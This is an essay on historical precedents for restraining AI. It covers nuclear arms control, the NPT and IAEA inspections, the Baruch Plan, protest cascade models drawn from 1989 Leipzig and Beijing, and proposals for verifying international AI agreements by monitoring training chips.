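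Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) described the meeting as a chance to work out rules for nuclear arms, though officials had low hopes of a major deal. According to China and Russia, the leaders agreed on a declaration that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026). They also promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought China had done well to avoid committing to three-way nuclear negotiations, which it considers unfair because its arsenal is much smaller.

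Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a conference to review it about every five years. The latest ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection.

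That may be too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute caused each deadlock: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and now Iran. Members continued to express support for the treaty itself. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions that went beyond Iran, over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

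Restraint on testing has lasted better. North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, even though the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force. The United States signed the treaty but the Senate rejected it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume.

### After the crowds went home

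Nuclear restraint has lasted without constant public attention. The freeze campaign had faded by 1985, but the United States and Russia went on agreeing to limits for another 25 years. Hardly anyone marched for New START. Presidents wanted it, officials knew how to negotiate it, and each side was used to counting the other's missiles. Public pressure had helped to start these habits of negotiating and counting in the 1980s.

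Restraint has lasted longest where nobody has to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is permanent, so it survives a failed conference, and a government that wants to leave has to say so and face the consequences. A country that hasn't tested a bomb for thirty years can continue to refrain without a new agreement. New START had an end date and allowed only one extension, so two hostile governments had to agree on something new, and they couldn't. Campaigners who win a temporary measure will probably need supporters again when it expires.

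Lack of public interest was not the only reason New START ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and Washington had begun to worry about facing two nuclear rivals instead of one. A large movement might not have overcome either problem. But letting the treaty end did politicians almost no political harm, whereas in 1982 it would have harmed them. In Shenzhen three presidents repeated Reagan's 1982 line about nuclear war, and no crowd outside demanded that they act on it.

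## The fall of the Berlin Wall and how protest grows suddenly

Mass protest can grow within weeks after decades without it. In June 1953, about 500,000 East Germans rose against their government, and Soviet tanks put down the revolt. Mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years, according to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997). Then, from 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. The Berlin Wall opened three days after the seventh march, and East Germany ceased to exist less than a year later.

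### From Leipzig to Bornholmer Street

The main trigger event, meaning a publicised event that brings many people into a movement, came on 11 September, when Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands did so within weeks. (About 340,000 people left East Germany for the West in the whole of 1989, fewer than the nearly 600,000 that a book review, Origins' *…And the Walls Came Tumbling Down*, gives for this crossing alone.) Thousands more camped at the West German embassy in Prague until the two German governments agreed to let them out by train. Early in October Erich Honecker, who had led East Germany since 1971, closed the border with Czechoslovakia, so people who wanted a different life could no longer get one by leaving.

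Leipzig already had a meeting place in St Nicholas Church, where a small congregation had prayed for peace on Mondays since the early 1980s. On 4 September around 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country (Deutschlandmuseum, *The SED hates Mondays!*), and later crowds were much bigger.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated crowd in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 |
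| 9 October | at least 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 6 November | 300,000 to 500,000 |

Lohmann gives the lower figure for 6 November. The higher one comes from *November 6, 1989*, a web page by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig's former secret police building. A crowd that large would have nearly equalled the city's population.

The Leipzig march of 9 October was especially dangerous. A week earlier the police had used dogs, shields and batons, and on 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, they had beaten demonstrators in several cities. Leipzig's hospitals cleared wards and prepared extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday, 9. October 1989*. At least for that evening, the marchers had elite allies in the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED). Three of its local secretaries joined a pastor, a cabaret performer and Kurt Masur, the conductor of the city's Gewandhaus Orchestra,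 in appealing for calm.

About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. The police chief suggested a retreat when the size of the crowd became clear. Honecker was not available, as Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* explains, and Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, let the marchers through. Historians still disagree about how much force Berlin had authorised. Egon Krenz, who replaced Honecker nine days later, afterwards claimed that he had made the decision. West German television, which most East Germans could watch, soon reported that tens of thousands had marched and nobody had fired.

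Krenz tried to calm the country with a new travel law, but the first draft offered so little that it provoked more protests. On 9 November officials wrote another version, which made permission to travel much easier to get but still required people to apply. Günter Schabowski, the party's spokesman, had barely looked at the text before he presented it at a live press conference that evening. When a journalist asked when it took effect, he said it was effective immediately, and hardly anyone noticed that people still had to apply.

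Thousands of East Berliners went to the crossings to see if it was true. The guards had no orders. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte writes that Harald Jäger, the senior officer on duty at Bornholmer Street, had served the regime loyally for 25 years and had helped build the Wall as a young man. He kept telephoning his superiors but got no useful answer. Shortly after 11:30 p.m. the first crowd went through to the West.

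### Why almost nobody expected it

In January 1989 Honecker said that the Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years. Most of his opponents would have thought this too pessimistic, but not absurd. According to FPRI's *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2013), even people who talked about the end of the Cold War imagined two blocs living together more calmly, and the idea that one of them would vanish seemed "dangerously unrealistic".

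Most ordinary Germans did not expect the change either. German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* shows that only 7 per cent of West Germans polled in 1983 expected the country's division to end in the foreseeable future. In 1989, with reforms under way in Moscow and Warsaw, 23 per cent did. Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) reports that when a polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected the revolution a year before, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

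East Germans already knew about the shortages, the secret police and the shootings at the border. But they didn't know how many of their neighbours would do something about these problems, or under what conditions.

### A hundred people in a square

Eleven years earlier, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out how a crowd can grow suddenly even if nobody's opinions change. His paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 waits for 80 others, perhaps because they have a family to support or care only mildly. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, the drawbacks shrink as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch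 any one rioter.

Imagine 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A protest cascade is growth of this kind, in which each person who joins makes others more willing to join.

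If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lunatic. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

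The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let $r_t$ be the proportion of people who have joined by time $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the proportion whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the crowd stops growing when it reaches a size where $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, about four people in a hundred end up rioting. If it is 13, practically everyone does. No pollster could reliably detect a difference that small.

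This probably exaggerates how fragile a real cascade is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's people follow their thresholds like machines. They replaced his strict rule with a probability of taking part:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,m(T-L)}}$$

Here $T$ is a person's threshold, $L$ is the percentage of the group already taking part, and $m$ sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. When $m$ is 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko used, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45 per cent chance of joining anyway. The group can then easily get past the gap in thresholds that ended Granovetter's riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made outcomes more predictable, especially in large groups, and that it could start a protest in a group with no natural instigator. Success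 then depended more on how much people cared. Leipzig had about half a million inhabitants, so one person staying at home would probably not have kept the SED in power.

The Leipzig turnout figures look like a cascade, but nobody measured people's thresholds for joining beforehand, and thresholds deduced from the turnout will always fit the theory. The thresholds also changed after 9 October, when marching became safer for everyone because the authorities had shown that they might not shoot.

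### Hidden opinions and surprising crowds

Kuran, an economist, added a reason why people can't see a cascade coming. People hide views that they think are dangerous to express, which he calls preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presented the theory in April 1989, some months before the East German marches began. People who come to dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. Their silence keeps it looking weak, and each of them overestimates how many of the others support the government.

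Discontent can therefore grow for years without any visible effect. Suppose that Granovetter's second crowd, which produces a single rioter, gets a little angrier, and one person's threshold drops from 2 to 1. The crowd looks the same as before, but the next time someone breaks a window, everyone will join in. Afterwards, people easily remember how angry they had been, so the revolution looks inevitable.

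Some evidence suggests that this happened in East Germany. A youth research institute in Leipzig found that young people were growing less attached to the state in the late 1980s, and the government kept the results secret. But Kuran's theory is hard to refute, because it gives no way to tell beforehand whether people in a quiet country are hiding their anger or just aren't very angry. Kuran more or less accepts this, since he predicts that revolutions will keep surprising everyone.

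In Susanne Lohmann's model, people are also unsure how bad the government is. Each has a little information from personal experience, and a demonstration lets them pool it. Its political impact depends on how turnout compares with what people expected:

$$\text{surprise} = \text{actual turnout} - \text{expected turnout}$$

The effect of a march depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. If 20,000 people come when 5,000 were expected, bystanders learn that discontent is more widespread than they thought. But a march of 50,000 can damage its own cause if people expected 100,000. Observers also learn much more from marchers with moderate views than from committed opponents of the government, who would have come anyway.

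Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) applies this to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. They came in five cycles: thirteen demonstrations in the autumn of 1989, ten in the weeks before the free election of March 1990, and then seven, five and seven. In her interpretation, the early marches made public what many people had known only privately about the regime, and the regime couldn't survive that. She argues that the later marches slowly died out because they had less to reveal. That is plausible, but they may also have shrunk because people had got the free elections they wanted. The two explanations are hard to separate because all 42 demonstrations took place in one city and were part of one revolution.

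Her 1997 essay gives a small example of how much expectations can matter. Ten people live under a government that will fall if at least three of them revolt. Each would gain 1 if it fell, and each has a private cost of revolting somewhere between 0 and 1. A person joins only if her chance of making the difference is greater than her cost. If everyone expects nobody to revolt, nobody does. But expecting each person to revolt with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, or of about 28 per cent, would be equally self-fulfilling. The revolt succeeds less than once in 200 attempts in the first case and more than half the time in the second, even though the people and the government are the same.

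Lohmann was arguing against the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who with two colleagues had surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents about their part in the protests and concluded that people joined because they overestimated their own influence. She objected that the survey took place in late 1990, when everyone knew that the protests had worked, and that people risk nothing by answering a question. Opp replied that we learn more about real protesters from surveys than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Both criticisms seem fair, since the memories were collected too late and nobody could test the models at the time.

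### The pastors' network

Better evidence on how the protests spread comes from church personnel records. For *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025) collected the biographies of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors, including where they had studied and worked. They treated two cities as connected if a pastor's career linked them, then compared these connections with weekly records of protests in 645 East German cities (University of Potsdam, *Peaceful Revolution*, December 2025).

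When a city had such a link to another city with a protest, its own chance of a protest the following week rose by 4.9 percentage points (the paper's summary gives the figure as "up to" 4.9). Protests were rare in any given city and week, so this was an increase of more than 60 per cent. Links to Leipzig had a stronger effect. The networks also mattered more in places far from Leipzig, where news was harder to get, and in places with local grievances such as pollution.

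Rebellious pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious cities, which would produce the same pattern without any influence between them. The researchers therefore looked separately at links from pastors' first jobs, which the church authorities usually assigned. They also ran a placebo test with pastors who had no real personal ties, to check that the links explained the pattern.

They estimate that without the networks there would have been 380 protests in the ten decisive weeks instead of 566, about a third fewer. That estimate depends on how far other channels, such as television, would have replaced the pastors, and the networks don't explain the other two-thirds of the protests. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, an earlier study by Opp and Christiane Gern (1993) of the role of friends and opposition groups, attributes the large demonstrations to political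 events together with existing ways of coordinating. The pastors helped people in one town find out, from someone they trusted, what people in another town had dared to do, but they didn't create the discontent behind the protests.

The Potsdam article adds that a significant proportion of the SED's roughly 2.3 million members and candidates also wanted change, regardless of what the pastors did, but didn't dare to go out on the streets on their own initiative.

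### Crowds, structure and accident

Mikhail Gorbachev's choices mattered at least as much here as they did in making the missile treaty possible. In 1953 Soviet tanks had saved the East German government. In 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet troops were stationed in the country, but Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. If he had sent them out, the marches would probably have ended as the 1953 revolt did.

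The economy was also failing. At the end of October 1989, East German planners warned their leaders that just stopping the growth of the country's foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 per cent the next year. But economic trouble alone explains the timing poorly. Linz and Stepan point out in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that stagnation and weak legitimacy had long existed across Eastern Europe, so something else must explain how quickly one government fell after another. They look for it in the links between domestic politics and events abroad, and Gorbachev's restraint is the obvious candidate.

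Emigration put a kind of pressure on the government that the marchers couldn't. Factories and hospitals lost staff, and the whole world could see people abandoning their flats and cars to get out. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) treats this "exit" and the "voice" of the demonstrations as working together. Most emigrants weren't trying to change East Germany and decided to leave family by family, so their departure hardly counts as collective public action. But it gave those who stayed a reason to march, and it left the government too worried to respond well.

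In *The Collapse*, Sarotte describes the opening of the Wall as "accidental and contingent" (quoted in War on the Rocks), and she warns would-be revolutionaries about how much had to go right. Hertle, in *The Fall of the Wall*, similarly calls the events an "unintended self-dissolution" of the regime. But Sarotte also said, in USC Dornsife's *From Berlin to Baghdad?* (2014), that by November the protesters were well organised enough to take advantage of the botched announcement.

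Schabowski's mistake explains why the Wall opened on that Thursday night, and why it happened so chaotically, but the government was rewriting its travel rules because people were leaving and marching. If he had read his notes more carefully, the border would probably still have opened within months, in a more orderly way. Without the crowds, Krenz might have had time to stabilise the country. So the protests probably made a large difference, but only because Moscow had already decided not to rescue the regime.

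### Beijing, June 1989

The Leipzig protests might have ended as China's did earlier that year. The demonstrations in Beijing that spring were larger, with perhaps a million people on the streets on some days in May. On the night of 3 June the army began shooting its way towards Tiananmen Square. It killed hundreds of people at least, and some estimates run into the thousands.

Events in Europe were part of the reason. Sarotte (2012), in *China's Fear of Contagion*, used records of Chinese leaders' meetings with foreign officials to show how closely the leaders were following the changes in Eastern Europe. They sent in the army on the same day that Poland held partly free elections, and one of their main motives was fear that the changes would spread to China. They also expected the United States to take "no real countermeasures". Protest in one country can frighten other governments into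 acting early, as well as encourage people elsewhere.

East Germany's leaders admired China's crackdown. On 9 October, while the crowd was gathering in Leipzig, Honecker received a Chinese deputy premier in East Berlin and praised it. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot* (Thompson, 2001) argues against treating either outcome as inevitable, since the East German leaders were just as hard-line as the Chinese. A more important difference may be how the two governments came to power, which an essay in The New York Review of Books puts first. China's Communists had won power in their own war, whereas Soviet arms had imposed the governments of Eastern Europe. Deng Xiaoping therefore had an army that would obey him, while Honecker depended on the Soviet army.

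Threshold models take the government's response as given. But a massacre makes protest more dangerous for everyone at once, so a crowd of a million can disappear overnight even if nobody has changed their mind about the government. Nobody comparing only the size of the crowds in Beijing in May 1989 and Leipzig that September would have expected the Leipzig protests to be the ones that succeeded.

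### What carries over to AI

East Germans were asking their own government for changes it could make without a rival state doing the same. People who want to restrain AI need a decision that foreign competitors also accept, because a cascade of protest that brought down the US government would not stop a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, from developing AI.

The mechanism is also weaker in a democracy. In Leipzig, fear kept many people at home, and each extra marcher made the next one safer. Someone who stays away from an AI rally in London or San Francisco is more likely to be busy, unconvinced or unaware of it. A bigger crowd may make the rally more interesting, but it can't reassure people who weren't afraid to attend.

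Kuran's theory applies even less well to the general public, because people say openly what they think of AI and pollsters publish the answers. A march against superintelligence therefore can't reveal a hidden majority as the Monday demonstrations did. It could still show how much people care, because protesting takes effort that answering a survey question doesn't, as Lohmann said of the Leipzig survey. But marching for an afternoon is a much weaker signal than marching past 8,000 armed men, so AI campaigners would need far more people to send an equally strong signal.

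Employees of AI companies and government officials may still be hiding private doubts. They have salaries, shares, careers and access to lose, and may not know how many colleagues agree with them. The SED members who wanted change and waited for others to move first were in a similar position. Granovetter suggested applying his model to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. A walkout by fifty senior researchers could show their colleagues that others inside the company share their doubts, which a march by fifty thousand members of the public could not. But hidden opinions may not always favour the protesters. Some employees may express more concern than they feel because their friends are worried, and some officials who talk about safety may privately want to win the race.

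The small size of today's AI protests is weak evidence of how large they will become. In Lohmann's terms, the rally of about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate would have changed minds only if observers had expected fewer. The Leipzig crowd of 4 September 1989 was not enormous either. Activists may not be the best judges of what comes next. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* (roughly, "If you go, I'll go too!"; Klein and Marx, 2017) describes a computer simulation in which critics of a political system gradually came to rate the chances of change higher than more contented people did. In the same simulation, people underestimated those chances in societies where they rarely mixed with new acquaintances.

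By November 1989, it was clear that dismissing the 1,200 people at St Nicholas Church would have been a mistake. But the congregation had been meeting there on Mondays since 1982, and it would have been correct to dismiss several hundred of the earlier meetings.

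## What international institutions can and cannot do

If a campaign persuaded governments to ban superintelligence, someone would still have to keep checking that nobody was building it. Governments first faced this kind of task with the atomic bomb, and their first attempt at it failed.

### The plan to give up the bomb

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. A group of consultants under Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which was ready by March. The consultants didn't think inspection would be enough, because if countries could legally mine uranium and run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each country meant to do with the product.

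The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that countries give up these activities. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever the plant was for, so cheating would be much easier to recognise. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

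Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out two weaknesses in the plan. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages, with the bombs last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. Oppenheimer also wrongly believed the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless in weapons.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. By then he had changed the plan considerably. Under his version, private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The original report had relied more on openness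 and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of each country's uranium.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each government would punish its own violators. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other members understood as a refusal.

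### Why Moscow refused, and how long the opening lasted

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan was reasonable. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, because the Americans didn't know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. A survey could also have shown the United States where to bomb. And the United States and its allies had a comfortable majority in the UN, so Soviet officials expected the United States to control any international authority in practice.

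A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many Americans were just as reluctant to compromise, because they expected a long monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949.

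Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and can imagine success only if history had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They admit that the Soviet side is less well documented.

They are more interested in how far the proposals got. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, and it officially offered to hand it to an international body. They give four reasons. People were terrified of the bomb. They had just lived through a war that made ordinary politics look like a failure. Governments were already creating new institutions, including the UN. And the scientists who had built the bomb, who had enormous prestige, were campaigning for international control.

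The opening was brief. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets, and support for international control fell. By the middle of the year, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Much of the earlier support had been shallow or cynical, and one historian they cite thinks Baruch meant his plan as propaganda from the start. The best evidence of sincerity is for the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, who do seem to have thought it would work. But by 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted to end the talks.

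*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of those lessons is that a rival won't accept a plan that locks in the leader's advantage. An American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead could look like the Baruch Plan to Beijing. By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to catch up.

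### How the IAEA works

In December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. It was "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946, as the online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* puts it, because it owned almost no uranium and couldn't forbid anyone to enrich more. At first its main job was to help countries adopt nuclear energy. It became the world's nuclear inspectorate only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections.

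Each of those countries has to declare how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the accounts, much as auditors check a warehouse. Over any period, they work out how much material is missing:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The difference between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount inspectors measure is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can measure radioactive liquids and powders perfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. So inspectors also put seals on containers, install cameras, compare buildings with their plans and take samples.

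If something is wrong, the inspectors report it to the agency's board, on which 35 governments sit. The board can find a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the five permanent members can veto them, so the problem Baruch wanted to remove is still there. (His critics thought the veto hardly mattered, since countries facing a nuclear cheat would do as they liked anyway.)

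Iraq was the agency's worst failure. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some at the same site, that the inspectors had no practical way to enter. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere.

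*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that governments designed the nuclear inspection system around declared sites, and that it repeatedly missed secret ones. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led them to strengthen it. In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an Additional Protocol, which countries can choose whether to sign. Those that do declare more and let inspectors visit suspect places at short notice.

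In North Korea, the agency's inspectors succeeded at least in detecting a false declaration, fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded to see the sites, North Korea refused and said it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council, which passed a resolution asking North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002.

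Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including the one under the Additional Protocol, had no known major failures as of 2023. That is encouraging, but the systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record wouldn't include undetected violations.

### Who wanted these bodies

Governments created international institutions mostly for their own reasons. No mass movement demanded an atomic energy agency in the 1950s, though when Eisenhower proposed one he was partly addressing a public frightened by the hydrogen bomb. Officials developed the Additional Protocol after the embarrassment of missing Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

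Public pressure had more effect in 1945. Some thirty atomic scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby, give interviews and explain the bomb to politicians. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit the United States to international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. The pressure produced a proposal but not an agreement. Some officials thought that being seen to negotiate would be enough, since they could blame the Soviets if the talks failed.

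The public didn't clearly want what the scientists wanted, either. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. In October 67 per cent wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council. Far more people favoured a promise than the institution that would enforce it. Public fear had increased support for international control, but after the spy stories broke it reduced that support just as strongly.

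AI campaigners who ask for an international authority may find the same gap. People who support a treaty in a poll may not support foreign inspectors in American data centres.

### When an agreement can be checked

An agreement is checkable when inspectors can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity without learning too much else. More access helps them catch cheating, but it also exposes more secrets. Let $a$ be the amount of access, $D(a)$ the chance of detecting serious cheating in time, and $L(a)$ the damage from secrets that leak. Governments need some level of access for which

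$$D(a) \ge D_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad L(a) \le L_{\max}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the least assurance they will accept and $L_{\max}$ is the most exposure they will tolerate. If the access that gives enough assurance also gives away too much, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would like one.

Scientists can estimate $D(a)$, but $D_{\min}$ is a political choice. In the test-ban talks, the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had worked out either number. Opponents of a ban could always describe some way of hiding an explosion, such as setting it off in a huge underground cavity, and treat the mere possibility as a reason to reject the treaty.

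The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to monitor than others. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses. In their account, the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can tell those uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widespread.

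| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: good prospects | Warships and tanks: limits are possible with little intrusion |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Uranium enrichment: close inspection, at a bearable price | Biotechnology, satellites, AI: a "dead zone" |

A technology's position in this table can change. Early Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and an American proposal to freeze missile numbers in 1964 failed, partly because it needed inspectors. A few years later the missiles were in silos, which satellites could photograph, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspectors. Weapons that attack satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. When the two sides tried to ban these weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted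 the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance with a treaty through a clever measurement. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart without opening a missile, by measuring the neutrons that came from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet, because no instrument can show, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, that a model will not do harm.

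In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can manage a supply chain or a swarm of drones, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which it was doing would learn a great deal about both uses. Instead of a treaty, they propose an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and markets.

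This might make military AI easier to limit. It would do much less to prevent superintelligence, since a company could build that in an ordinary commercial data centre without breaking the cartel's rules.

### Checking chips

Baker proposes checking the chips that train AI, which are physical objects from a few factories, instead of trying to inspect AI as such. He considers rules about training on these chips, such as requiring a developer to stop if a model reaches a certain level of skill at hacking. Features built into the chips would help to show whether developers were complying.

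He then asks whether governments overcame similar versions of the likely objections in the nuclear case. Governments would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all countries have told the IAEA where their nuclear facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Inspectors would have to visit to check that the chips were present and nobody had tampered with them. He roughly calculates that this would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. No law or custom allows such visits now, but the nuclear system also started small, with the IAEA inspecting research reactors before whole national programmes.

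The most difficult secrets are in the chips. Baker relies on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips, check that the fingerprints matched the record, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the record was accurate. In principle they could do this on a computer that the developer controlled, and leave without a copy of the model.

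Baker concludes that these problems could be reduced to a level that governments have managed before. But first, engineers would have to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips, and governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete inspection system whose powers they could quickly extend if they later chose to. He doesn't argue that governments will want such a system, and he notes that they currently care less about AI risk than they did about nuclear war. His argument also depends on keeping track of the chips, which smuggling and future designs could make harder.

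*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into six layers of verification, so that an agreement wouldn't depend on any single one. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Many of these tools don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker. Daley mentions later work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow checking tasks. This is progress, but still far from a whole system that can withstand a foreign intelligence service.

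Daley is less hopeful than Baker because he thinks the problems make one another worse. If the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, the records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Better AI would help inspectors find cheating, but it would also help spies extract secrets from the same records, so it would raise both $D(a)$ and $L(a)$. Each side would then restrict what it hands over, critics at home would point to the remaining doubt and demand more inspection, and the fear of spying would grow. Daley suggests that scientists from both countries begin testing equipment together before there is a treaty, as seismologists did for nuclear tests, although that work took twenty years.

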